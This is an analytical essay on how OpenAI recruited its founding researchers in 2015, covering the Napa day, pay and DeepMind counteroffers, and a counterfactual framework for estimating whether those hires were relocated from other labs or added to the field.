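# Where OpenAI's researchers would have worked had it never been founded

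## How OpenAI recruited its first researchers

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests small sums in very young companies. The laboratory started with nine people, some of whom had offers from much larger companies when they joined.

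The emails and interviews that record how OpenAI recruited its first researchers also record who else made them offers. Working out where they would have worked if OpenAI had never been founded therefore has to start with how they came to join.

### The market for deep-learning researchers in 2015

Most of the recruits worked on deep learning, a way of building software by training large networks of simple computing units on data instead of writing the rules by hand. Researchers had explored it for decades with modest results. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won by a wide margin the field's main contest in recognising objects in photographs, using a deep network called AlexNet. Speech recognition and translation improved soon after. Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's first chief technology officer, was then an engineer at the payments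 company Stripe. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled seeing a new "deep learning for X" on the forum Hacker News what felt like every day.

Few people could do this work, because before 2012 only a handful of professors trained doctoral students in neural networks. The best known were Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York. A doctorate takes around five years, so the number of researchers could not grow quickly when companies wanted to hire them. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports an estimate by the Canadian laboratory Element AI that 22,000 people in the world could do serious AI research, about double the previous year's figure. The number in 2015 must have been much smaller, though such estimates depend heavily on what counts as serious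 research. The scarcity raised pay. By 2018, specialists with little or no industry experience could get between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock, and the best-known researchers could get millions. *Wired*'s April 2016 article on OpenAI repeated a remark by Peter Lee of Microsoft that a top AI researcher cost more than a top quarterback prospect in American professional football.

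Three industrial laboratories did most of the hiring in leading-edge AI research. Google Brain was Google's deep-learning group. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, had belonged to Google since 2014 but ran separately. Facebook had opened its AI research laboratory, FAIR, under LeCun in 2013. Hinton had gone to Google, so Bengio was the only one of the three professors still working entirely in a university.

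In 2015 FAIR was hiring AI researchers at the same level as Google, and some of the most promising people were still finishing doctorates. Musk therefore overstated Google's hold on talent when he testified, in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, that Google then had all the money, all the computers and all the talent for AI (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). University researchers could also do important work without Google's machines. Sutskever explained why in a June 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) later published: a big cluster of computers had until recently let its owner run more experiments, but not a much larger one, and so "an academic lab could compete with Google". That was ceasing to be true by 2017, but in 2015 a gifted student could still do such research at either a university or a company.

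### From Altman's email to the Napa day

The first written trace of the plan is an email from Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first, and proposed that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this and other messages released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman thought "we could get many of the top ~50" to work on such a project if a nonprofit held the technology and the staff earned what they might at a successful start-up. He offered no basis for the number, but it does show how small the field looked to a well-connected outsider, since recruiting a few dozen people could be enough to make a project serious.

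A month later, Altman had a smaller, more practical plan. He wanted to start with a group of seven to ten, working in a spare YC building in Mountain View for a competitive salary and YC stock. He also asked Musk to come by about once a month to talk with the researchers, and added that Musk's public support alone would help with recruiting. Musk agreed to all of it.

Neither Altman nor Musk was an AI researcher, so they next put the idea to people who were. That summer Altman invited a group to a private dinner. Musk arrived late, according to Hao (2025), *Book excerpt*. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money*, a reprint of a New York Times article, places the dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, near the offices of Silicon Valley's investors. The guests included Sutskever, then a researcher at Google Brain, and Brockman, who had left Stripe in May. Brockman dates the dinner to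 August 2015 and remembers guests arriving with their own ideas, while Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of building safe AI in a project for humanity's benefit. In answers that Futurism collected, Brockman said he began working full-time on putting the group together after the dinner.

Brockman was an odd choice of recruiter because he was, by his own description, a relative newcomer who was learning deep learning from tutorials, blog posts and online competitions. When he first got curious about the field, he knew one person in it. That person's introductions kept leading him back to his smartest college friends, which he took as a strong sign that something real was happening. He still needed a list of candidates, so he went to Bengio, who had trained or worked with many of them and had no company of his own to staff. According to *Wired*, the two met and listed the best researchers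 in the field, and Brockman began contacting them.

Many researchers liked the idea but hesitated. Brockman took the ten he most wanted to Napa Valley for a day and invited them all to join at the end of the trip. He gave them three weeks to decide, *Wired* reported. Nine of them accepted.

That is a remarkable rate for a laboratory that had no name, no office of its own and no results. A good part of the explanation is that the ten faced a coordination problem. A researcher's work depends on colleagues, so a new laboratory with nine other excellent people in it was an attractive place, and the same laboratory with nobody in it was a way to waste two years. Write *w* for the value a researcher puts on the best alternative job, and *v*(*k*) for the value of the new laboratory when *k* of the other invitees join, with *v* rising as *k* rises. Suppose that

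*v*(0) < *w* < *v*(8).

Then two outcomes are stable, because each invitee does better to stay put if nobody else is going and to go if at least eight others are. Changing what each invitee expects the rest to do is enough to move the group from one outcome to the other, without extra money or a change in anyone's view of the mission. If one of the ten refuses, the other nine still do better to go, because each would be joining eight others and *v*(8) exceeds *w*.

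A day together was a much better way to produce that change than separate phone calls, in which each candidate has only the recruiter's word that the others are keen. The candidates could see who else had come and judge their interest directly, and they then received the same question at the same time with the same deadline. Summify's *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, a machine-made summary of a podcast interview with Brockman, says he organised Napa to overcome a "symmetry problem", before any official offers or structures were in place. The phrase fits the account above, but a machine summary is weak evidence of the exact wording. The podcast's own description, in The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), adds that the day produced a three-step technical plan. According to Summify, the steps were to solve reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward),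 then unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), and then gradually to learn more complicated things. So the ten spent at least part of the day doing something like the work they would do together, which let them judge one another as future colleagues better than a dinner would.

It is less clear who refused. Summify's notes on the interview mention an unnamed potential early team member who "ultimately went to Google Brain", but nothing firmly identifies that person as the tenth person at Napa. Still, this is a small piece of direct evidence about where researchers would otherwise have worked, since at least one person whom OpenAI hoped to have at the start went to an established laboratory instead.

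### The founding team

OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December with nine names. The table gives the post each person held before.

| Founding member | Previous post |
|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever (research director) | Research scientist at Google Brain |
| Greg Brockman (chief technology officer) | Chief technology officer of Stripe, until May 2015 |
| Trevor Blackwell | Partner at Y Combinator; founder of a robotics company |
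| Vicki Cheung | Software engineer at start-ups, among them the language-teaching company Duolingo |
| Andrej Karpathy | Doctoral student at Stanford |
| Durk Kingma | Doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam |
| John Schulman | Doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley |
| Pamela Vagata | Software engineer at Facebook |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Doctoral student at New York University, with internships at Nvidia, Google and Facebook |

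Only one of the nine people on this list left a research post at Google, although OpenAI's founding is often described as a raid on the company. That person was the most senior researcher of the nine. Four others were finishing doctorates, and the remaining four were engineers, of whom only Vagata came from a company with a leading AI laboratory. Several of the students also had ties to Google and its rivals through internships and job offers, but failing to recruit a graduate is different from losing an employee.

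The launch post also named five advisers: Bengio, the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine, the computing pioneer Alan Kay, and Vishal Sikka of the Indian technology company Infosys. Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, took leave and joined the staff in June 2016.

In November, when the project was still called YC AI, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement. The draft, YC Research's *Introducing YC AI*, lists ten founding members, one of whom, the Facebook engineer Keith Adams, is missing from the December roster. Without Brockman, the draft has nine people, the same number who said yes after Napa, and the final roster has eight. Adams may have accepted and then withdrawn, but the match may also be a coincidence, since nobody has published the Napa guest list and some of the engineers may have joined by another route.

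### The pitch and the pay

Brockman and Musk discussed the announcement as a way to recruit researchers. Brockman wrote in November that the messaging should appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire", and that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group. On 8 December Musk wrote, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Musk also had the funding pledge raised from $100 million in the draft to $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. In the published announcement, OpenAI gave the larger figure but said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

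The launch post offered researchers freedom from commercial pressure. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no shareholders to satisfy and could aim its research at whatever would most benefit people in general. Brockman told Stratechery that the nonprofit was Altman's idea. The post also said OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*, Brockman spoke of research over years and decades and named Xerox PARC, the company laboratory where much of the personal computer took shape in the 1970s, as an inspiration. The roster was also part of the pitch, because it showed researchers who their colleagues would be.

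Openness was the most concrete of these promises, but the founders held it conditionally. Under the November draft, the group would share its work freely "with an exception for safety", but the December post contains no such exception. Three weeks after the launch, an outside correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released copy, wrote to Musk that giving AI away might be dangerous. Sutskever answered on 2 January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as the field got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI did publish its early work, so the promise was not false for the people who took it up in 2015, but the exchange shows that the founders valued openness partly as a way of competing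 for staff. Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR also published a great deal, so a recruit who cared only about publishing had no pressing reason to leave them.

OpenAI's standard offer letter, which Brockman was sending out in November 2015, gave a salary of $175,000. A second letter promised 0.25% of each YC batch (the group of start-ups that YC takes in together) during the recruit's time there. Altman had tied the stock's value to YC's companies rather than to the researchers' own work, so that nobody would have a financial reason to push a particular result. Musk thought this made the incentives less clear and asked for the default to be a cash bonus, which recruits could convert into stock of YC or perhaps SpaceX.

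### DeepMind's counteroffers

OpenAI chose to announce itself at the end of the field's main annual conference, then called NIPS, held that week in Montreal. Almost everyone who might want to hire the founding team was there. *Wired* reported that rivals who had heard about the project made late offers large enough to delay the announcement.

At 11:30 on the morning of Friday 11 December, the day OpenAI was to be announced, Altman emailed Musk that he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone in OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day "to try to kill it". He said DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", and asked whether Musk objected to immediately raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk replied by asking whether Sutskever, who had wavered for weeks, was a solid yes. By 12:15 Sutskever had firmly committed. At 12:35 Altman reported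 that the team felt great and was joking about the DeepMind offers, and that the news would go out at 1:30. That afternoon Musk congratulated the new staff and told them that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

All this comes from one side. Altman was passing on a rumour to a donor whose consent he wanted for a pay rise, and the messages do not show how many of the offers DeepMind went on to make. Some competing bids were certainly real, since Brockman recorded several two months later, with figures.

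The reported plan makes sense as strategy, though. If each recruit's decision depends on the others', a rival can hire away two or three of the best instead of outbidding OpenAI for all nine, and the rest will no longer have the laboratory they agreed to join. OpenAI's response addressed the same weakness. In a February 2016 message in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman wrote that the day after the launch, the founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 without waiting for anyone to ask. The raise included people with no rival offer. In return, the founders requested "a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers", which gave each member some assurance that the others would stay.

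### Mission or money

OpenAI's people have generally said that they joined for the mission. "I turned down offers for multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI", Sutskever told Metz in 2018, adding that others had done the same. *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024) repeats Zaremba's remark to *Wired* about competitors' bids, that "the amount of money was borderline crazy". LeCun, whose laboratory was among the losing bidders, replied that OpenAI paid its staff like industry workers.

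Brockman's February 2016 email makes it possible to check. The founding team by then earned $275,000 in salary plus "25bps of YC stock", a basis point being a hundredth of one per cent. New recruits would get $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, which they could take as 12 basis points of YC stock instead. Brockman arrived at that exchange rate by discounting the stock at 20% a year over the eight years before anyone could sell it. The sum works if each year of waiting removes a fifth of the value:

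$125,000 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ $745,000,

which is close to the $750,000 that he gave as the stock's eventual worth. Supposing that the founders' 25 basis points measure the same kind of stake, they were worth about $260,000 on the same reckoning. That puts a founding member's package at roughly $535,000 a year. Brockman granted that the stock was hard to value exactly, and a cautious recruit might have counted it at much less. But the salary alone comes close to the bottom of the range that Metz reported for newcomers to industry in 2018, and the whole package is a little above the top of it.

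LeCun was right about the level of pay. A doctoral student who joined OpenAI earned several times a junior professor's salary, so joining was not the sacrifice that the word "nonprofit" suggests. The founders seem to have sensed that it would be awkward to call the pay low. Musk's draft of the opening paragraph and Altman's revision both included the clause "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The version that OpenAI published three days later dropped the clause and described the work as difficult instead.

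Sutskever's statement can also be true, because it compares OpenAI's pay with the best rival bid rather than with an ordinary industry salary. Several rival bids in Brockman's list are far above anything in OpenAI's standard offer, and for the people who had them, something other than money decided the matter. It is harder to say whether that was the mission, because the offer also included the colleagues, the freedom to choose problems and the chance to be there at the start. We also hear mainly from those who accepted. In February 2016, one person Brockman was still trying to recruit was worried about taking a large pay cut, and Brockman thought OpenAI might have lost an internship candidate over a difference of about $2,000 a month.

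The founders' conduct suggests that they doubted the mission alone would attract researchers. They raised pay by more than half within a day of the launch. When Brockman asked in February whether to keep flat salaries or make exceptions for the strongest candidates, Musk told him to go higher: "Whatever it takes to bring on ace talent is fine by me." Nobody tested whether these researchers would have come for a university salary, so the most one can safely conclude is that the mission and the chance to work with one another could outweigh a higher offer once OpenAI was paying industry salaries.

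### The first year in numbers

In 2016 OpenAI employed 52 people and spent about $11 million, a little over 1% of what its donors had pledged. More than $7 million of the spending went on salaries and other benefits. Metz took these figures from the tax filing that OpenAI had to publish as a nonprofit.

Pay at OpenAI was uneven. If the total was close to $7 million, the average for the 52 people was about $135,000, well below the standard salary, which would make sense if many of them were interns or worked for only part of the year. The three best-known researchers in the filing, Sutskever, Abbeel and Ian Goodfellow (who came from Google in March), together received a little over $3.1 million including signing bonuses, more than two-fifths of that total. Metz observed that OpenAI's figures might understate what such people could command, because a nonprofit cannot grant stock options. The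 YC stock partly made up for this for the founding team.

OpenAI grew more slowly after its first year. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, Abbeel and two others left to start a robotics company, and Karpathy moved to Tesla. In July 2017 Sutskever put the headcount at 55 and proposed to reach 200 by January 2020. In an email that OpenAI has since released, he explained that the laboratory was now "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

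## What it means to say OpenAI moved or created a researcher

OpenAI's headcount of 55 in July 2017 includes people who would otherwise have been doing research at Google that month, and it may include others who would have been working outside the field. To find out what the founding changed, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody could observe.

Economists who appraise public spending routinely subtract what would have happened anyway. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a manual for British officials judging housing and local growth schemes, gives the example of a place where jobs grow from 8,000 to 20,000 over ten years with a public project. If employment would have reached 15,000 without the project, the project added 5,000 jobs, not 12,000. If employment would have fallen to 5,000, it added 15,000. In the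 same way, fifty hires at OpenAI could mean fifty more people in frontier AI research or almost none, depending on what they would have done otherwise.

### Relocated, added and brought forward

A *relocated researcher* is a recruit who, without OpenAI, would have been a frontier researcher at another lab in the same year. A frontier researcher does research at an organisation that trains or designs some of the most advanced AI systems of its time, which in 2015 meant chiefly Google Brain, DeepMind and FAIR. Suppose an engineer joins OpenAI in 2016 and would otherwise have gone to Google to rank advertisements with neural networks. She is not a relocated researcher, because although she would have used many of the same tools at Google, she would have been applying known methods in a product team. A list of OpenAI staff who had worked at Google or Facebook, or could have, will therefore overstate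 relocation if it includes people like her.

An *added researcher* is a recruit who would not have been a frontier researcher that year without OpenAI. The engineer is one example. A recruit who would otherwise have stayed in a strong university group, publishing papers on the same problems, also counts as added, because universities are not on the list of frontier labs. This is awkward for 2015, when by Sutskever's account an academic lab could still compete with Google. One could widen the definition to include the best university groups, but then almost every gifted doctoral student of 2015 would already have been a frontier researcher, and OpenAI could not have added them by definition. It seems better to keep the narrow definition, under which an added researcher is an addition to the frontier labs but not necessarily to science.

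A *researcher brought forward* is a recruit who would have become a frontier researcher anyway, but later. Suppose a student leaves her doctorate for OpenAI in the summer of 2016, and would otherwise have finished it and joined Google Brain in the summer of 2018. She counts as an added researcher in 2017 and a relocated one in 2019, so whether OpenAI created her depends on the year. OpenAI gave the frontier labs two years of her work, less whatever her unfinished doctorate would have contributed to the field.

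The UK government's *The additionality of housing supply interventions* (2023) counts an activity as additional if an intervention makes it happen "earlier", and not only if it would otherwise never have happened. The research behind that document covered some 100 past schemes and found that where part of a development would have gone ahead without public money, the scheme had mainly affected its timing and type. OpenAI probably had a similar effect on its youngest recruits. Companies were already paying a great deal for people who had only just finished their doctorates, so a student good enough for OpenAI in 2016 would probably have gone into industry before long anyway.

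It would be arbitrary to set a length of delay at which a recruit counts as "added" rather than "brought forward". Counting in researcher-years avoids the need for a cut-off. A recruit whom OpenAI brought forward by two years counts as two researcher-years, and one it brought forward by ten years counts as ten.

### Employer, work and the size of the field

Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, Musk said that the company would not exist without him. The technology news site The Decoder quotes him as saying he "recruited the key people, taught them everything I know". Recruiting people changes who employs them, and teaching them might change what they can do, but neither shows that the world gained AI researchers. People often confuse three questions: who would have employed a researcher without OpenAI, what the researcher would have worked on, and whether the field would have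 been smaller.

OpenAI can change a researcher's employer, their research topic and the size of the field, in any combination. If a researcher working on robot hands at Google Brain moves to OpenAI and continues the same work, and Google fills the empty post with a physicist who has never worked in AI, the field gains one person, the physicist. If the researcher instead switches from robotics to language at OpenAI and Google leaves the post empty, a staff directory would show the same move. But the field would stay the same size, with one more person working on language and one fewer on robotics.

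Which question matters depends on why one asks. Musk's stated worry was about employers, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported his testimony that Google had "no counterbalance". A laboratory could address that worry by hiring its whole staff from Google, without adding anyone to the field. Someone who wants to know whether OpenAI sped up AI needs to answer the other two questions, because moving a researcher between equally good laboratories does not speed up AI if the researcher does the same work and the old laboratory does not hire a replacement.

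The definitions above cover where a researcher would have worked and whether the job was frontier research. They do not settle how large the field would have been, which also depends on what the labs that lost researchers did next. They also do not settle what each researcher would have worked on. The best evidence for that is what the same people did before and after OpenAI.

### Which world without OpenAI

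"Without OpenAI" can mean several things. In the simplest case, nobody starts a new lab, and the recruits choose among the employers that existed in 2015. Alternatively, Musk or Altman might have funded a different lab, or a similar start-up might have appeared a few years later, under the same founders or others.

Musk or Altman could plausibly have founded a different lab instead. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million and, in testimony quoted by The Decoder, said he could have started it as a for-profit company but chose not to. Altman had proposed the project to Musk and might have gone ahead on a smaller scale without Musk's money. Musk's interest also extended beyond OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman told the jury that Musk's departure from the board in 2018 raised questions about OpenAI's funding and about "Mr. Musk's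 competitive effort".

There is less evidence about a later start-up. DeepMind had shown by 2010 that a small company could set out to build general AI, so the idea did not depend on OpenAI. But Anthropic, the best-known later example, is poor evidence because former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and they might never have worked together without OpenAI.

Philosophers have a standard account of what "would have" claims mean, and it helps with part of this. David Lewis proposed in 1973 to compare possible worlds, that is, complete ways in which things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C holds in all the A-worlds nearest to ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives a slightly simplified formal version. Write *f*(*w*, A) for the set of A-worlds most similar to the actual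 world *w*. The conditional is true when

*f*(*w*, A) ⊆ C,

or in words, when every world in that set is also a world where C holds.

Overall similarity to our world is the wrong test for choosing which world without OpenAI to compare with ours. The most similar one would contain a near-copy of OpenAI under another name, which hired the same people and released something very like ChatGPT. By that test, OpenAI would have made almost no difference, whatever other job offers anyone had. Kit Fine made the same objection in 1975, using a different example. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world where Nixon presses it and a faulty wire prevents the launch is much more like ours than a world in ruins.

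Lewis replied in 1979 with an order of priorities for judging similarity. The first is to avoid large and widespread breaches of the laws of nature, the second is to match actual history exactly for as long as possible, and the third is to avoid even small, local breaches. Approximate resemblance after history has diverged counts for little or nothing, so we can't assume a near-copy of OpenAI just to keep the later world familiar. History should run as it did until shortly before the founding, change in some small way, and then take its natural course.

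It is hard to find a small change that would have prevented OpenAI's founding. If Sutskever had said no at noon on 11 December 2015, the other recruits would still have had their offers and the donors would still have made their pledges, so OpenAI would probably have opened anyway, then or in January. The change would have to come earlier, perhaps in the weeks after the day in Napa, when most of the invitees might have stayed away if they had expected others to refuse. But Altman would still have wanted a laboratory and Musk would still have been worried about Google, so they might well have tried again in 2016. The smallest change that prevents a 2015 opening may therefore only delay the lab. For no new lab to open at all, the founders would have had to give up or keep failing, which is a bigger departure from what happened than it sounds.

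Lewis's account does not determine which of these to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who had developed a similar theory a few years earlier, both admitted that the analysis was incomplete. Its formal rules fix which inferences between counterfactuals are valid, but many different measures of similarity satisfy them. Even Lewis's 1979 priorities do not settle whether Altman would have tried again, because that depends on Altman himself.

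Lewis and Stalnaker also disagreed about whether several worlds can be equally near. Stalnaker allowed at most one nearest world, so for any recruit who could have worked elsewhere, either "without OpenAI she would have gone to DeepMind" or "without OpenAI she would not have gone to DeepMind" is true, even if nobody can discover which. Lewis allowed ties. If she goes to DeepMind in some of the nearest worlds and stays at her university in others, both sentences are false, and we can say only that she might have gone. Lewis's view seems to better describe a student who has two attractive offers and has not yet decided. A probability is a natural way to record such a case, though Lewis's theory does not provide one.

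Philosophers also disagree about which facts to carry over into the imagined world. The encyclopedia's example is Jones, who always wears his hat in the rain and otherwise wears it at random. On a rainy day, it would be wrong to say that he would have worn the hat even if it had been dry, because he wore it because of the rain. But someone who declines to bet on a coin that then lands heads can rightly say, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won", because the toss did not depend on the bet. Lewis's priorities do not handle the coin well, since the toss comes after the point of change, and he conceded that he did not know why some such cases came out differently. Some later theorists replaced similarity with causal models, in which one changes a single fact and whatever depends on it, and keeps everything else the same.

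The causal rule is more useful for interpreting job offers. If DeepMind made someone an offer before it had heard of OpenAI, it would also have made that offer in a world without OpenAI. A company that made a counteroffer to stop someone from leaving for OpenAI would not have made the same offer in that world. The counteroffer is still evidence that the company valued the person and might have employed them, but the amount reflects a bidding war that would not have happened.

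For researchers hired in 2015 and 2016, a world with no new lab is still the best starting baseline. The rival employers in that world existed and made offers, and even a determined second attempt to start a lab would have taken some months to organise. This baseline becomes less reliable with each later year, because it becomes more likely that someone else would have started a lab by then.

### Counting the researchers

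Give each recruit *i* a number *p*ᵢ, the chance that without OpenAI this person would have been at another frontier lab in the year in question. The expected numbers of relocated and added researchers are then

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ and *A* = Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ).

Relocated and added researchers sum to the number of hires, so each additional researcher counted as relocated means one fewer counted as added. The Homes and Communities Agency does similar arithmetic for training courses. If a quarter of a scheme's 200 places would have existed anyway, the scheme added 150. But the agency prefers appraisers to work out specifically what would have happened without the scheme rather than assume a percentage. For OpenAI, that means estimating *p* person by person where offers and letters survive.

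*A* is not yet the gain to the field, because a lab that loses a researcher may hire another. Let *b* be the share of the lost posts that end up with someone from outside frontier research. The "end up" matters. If Google fills a gap with a researcher from FAIR, the gap has only moved to FAIR, and it goes on moving until some lab hires an outsider or leaves the post empty. The field's gain is then

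*G* = *A* + *bR*.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that OpenAI makes 50 hires with an average *p* of 0.6, so *R* = 30 and *A* = 20. If the labs that lost researchers replace none of them, the field gains 20 people. If those labs fill half of the 30 lost posts from outside the field, it gains 20 + 15 = 35, and if they fill all of them that way, it gains 50. In the last case, the field grows by OpenAI's full headcount, even though most of OpenAI's staff would have worked in the field anyway. So neither evidence that OpenAI hired its people from Google nor a count of 50 new jobs is enough to establish how many people it added to the field.

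*What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, approaches the question of what value of *b* to expect from the worker's side. It considers how many more jobs a field gains when one more person offers to work in it. This number, which we can call *j*, lies between 0 and 1. Where the number of places is fixed, as in British medical training, *j* is about 0, because the newcomer takes a place that someone else would have had. In an ordinary market where employers and workers respond equally strongly to wages, *j* is one half. In very specialised work *j* may be close to 1, because employers there take anyone who meets a high standard and cannot find enough such people.

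The same reasoning can run backwards. If one more available person creates *j* jobs at the existing labs, losing one person should remove *j* jobs, and the labs should refill the remaining share:

*b* = 1 − *j*.

A lab with a fixed headcount replaces everyone it loses, but a lab that already hires every sufficiently good person it can find has nobody left to fill a vacancy. The frontier labs of 2015 seem closer to the second kind, because few people could do the work and a doctorate took years, so *b* probably started low and rose as more students finished. This argument is only theoretical, and evidence of how the labs actually hired after losing people could show it to be wrong.

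The result also depends heavily on which world without OpenAI we use for comparison. Suppose Musk had instead funded a different frontier lab, which hired 40 of the same 50 people. If the other ten keep their average *p* of 0.6, *R* is 46 and *A* is only 4. But *b* applies to just six of those 46 posts, the ones at labs that really existed, because a lab that nobody founded cannot hire replacements. If outsiders fill half of those six, the gain is 4 + 3 = 7, compared with 35 in the world with no new lab. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but no plausible adjustment to individual values of *p* would matter as much as this change of baseline.

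For the same reason, one should not treat the uncertainties about each recruit as independent. If 50 people each had an independent 0.6 chance of having been relocated, the number relocated would usually be between about 23 and 37. If instead the average chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4, the overall average is still 0.6, but the number relocated is probably near 40 or near 20, and 30 is one of the less likely results.

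The formula counts researchers without adjusting for differences in their ability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours withdrew its earlier suggestion that a person's direct contribution in a job hardly counts because someone else would have done it. It argued that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, that its first choice may be much better than the next, and that the displaced candidate does something useful elsewhere. The gap between the first choice and the next is especially important in a field where a handful of people produced many of the main results. If a replacement does half the work of the person who left, the middle case above yields 27.5 researchers' worth of work (20 + 7.5) instead of 35.

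A headcount will also tend to make OpenAI's direct addition look larger than it was, because the strongest recruits had the most offers and so are likely to have the highest values of *p*. Suppose a star with a *p* of 0.95 does work worth five times that of a beginner with a *p* of 0.3. By headcount, OpenAI added 0.75 of the two researchers, or 38%. Weighted by the value of their work, it added 0.95 out of 6, or 16%.

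The formula also leaves out any effect OpenAI had on people it never hired. OpenAI may have drawn students into the field by raising pay or making AI research look exciting, but raising pay may also have made researchers too expensive for some smaller employers. The UK government's housing research found that nearby prices rose around new developments in 44% of cases and fell in 38%. The housing market differs from the market for researchers, but this finding is a reason not to assume that a newcomer's effect on its neighbours must go one way.

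Finally, *p* changes with the year. The student would have reached Google Brain in the summer of 2018. A researcher whom OpenAI hired from Google would, if it had not hired him, have become slightly more likely each year to leave frontier research for a university or his own company. The table gives invented values of *p* for both people on 31 December of each year.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
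|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, *p* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Google researcher, *p* | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Relocated, *R* | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Added, *A* | 1.05 | 1.15 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

If both stay at OpenAI throughout, it has added about one researcher at the end of 2016 and about a third of one at the end of 2018. The part due to the student shrinks once she would have arrived without OpenAI, while the part due to the Google researcher slowly grows.

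## Sutskever's choice between Google and OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever is the recruit whose invented *p* is easiest to replace with an estimate. He was the most senior researcher at the founding, Google tried hard to keep him, and he has since discussed the choice in an interview and under oath. It is much harder to tell how much the rest of the founding team depended on him.

### From Toronto to Google Brain

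In the University of Toronto's *This U of T alum is leading AI research*, an interview from early in his time at OpenAI, Sutskever recalled that in 2003, after his second year of mathematics, he asked the associate chair for undergraduate studies about research in machine learning. She sent him to Geoffrey Hinton, who gave him a few papers to read and then a project to improve Stochastic Neighbor Embedding, an algorithm that arranges complicated data on a map so that similar items lie close together.

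Sutskever stayed in Toronto for his doctorate, and Stanford eCorner (2023) lists a Google Graduate Fellowship from 2010 to 2012 among his honours. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet and then formed the company DNNresearch, which Google bought within a few months. After a short postdoc at Stanford, Sutskever joined Google Brain as a research scientist in 2013. Krizhevsky and Hinton went to Google too. By 2015 Sutskever's ties to Google were five years old, and Hinton, who had taught him most of what he knew about neural networks, worked there.

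### The weeks before the launch

Sutskever had been at the summer dinner, and by late November he was acting like a founder in some ways. Altman told Musk on 20 November, in a message included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, that the new nonprofit's board would start with the two of them and Sutskever. Two days later Brockman mentioned that he, Altman and Sutskever were thinking about names for the laboratory.

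Sutskever was helping to name the laboratory, and its founders wanted him on the board, but he had not yet decided to work there, so Musk was still asking about "a solid yes" on the day of the launch. Musk offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain and said he had told his assistant that this was his top priority at any hour. Just over an hour before the announcement was due, Altman replied that Sutskever "just gave his word".

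Sutskever told the Toronto interviewer that it had been "an extremely difficult decision". He had been very happy at Google Brain, which he thought was on a very strong trajectory, and he said, "I would be taking no risk by staying and have much to gain". The emails from the day itself support his account, and as research director of a rival laboratory, he had no reason to flatter Google by exaggerating how hard the choice had been.

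Sutskever's choice is the best available evidence of what he would have done without OpenAI. He came close to staying at Google even when the alternative was a new laboratory with rich donors, hand-picked colleagues and the top research job. Without that offer, he would have had the same reasons to stay and much less reason to leave.

### What Google offered and what OpenAI paid

Sutskever gave a figure for Google's bid when he testified in Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026. Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, reported that he had declined an annual salary of $6 million at Google to join OpenAI. *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), a post on the AI-lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives the same sum but describes it as Google's offer to pay him to work for DeepMind. The reports also differ over whether the $6 million was "salary". Google would normally have paid a large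 part of such a package in stock, so it may be safer to read the figure as total yearly pay.

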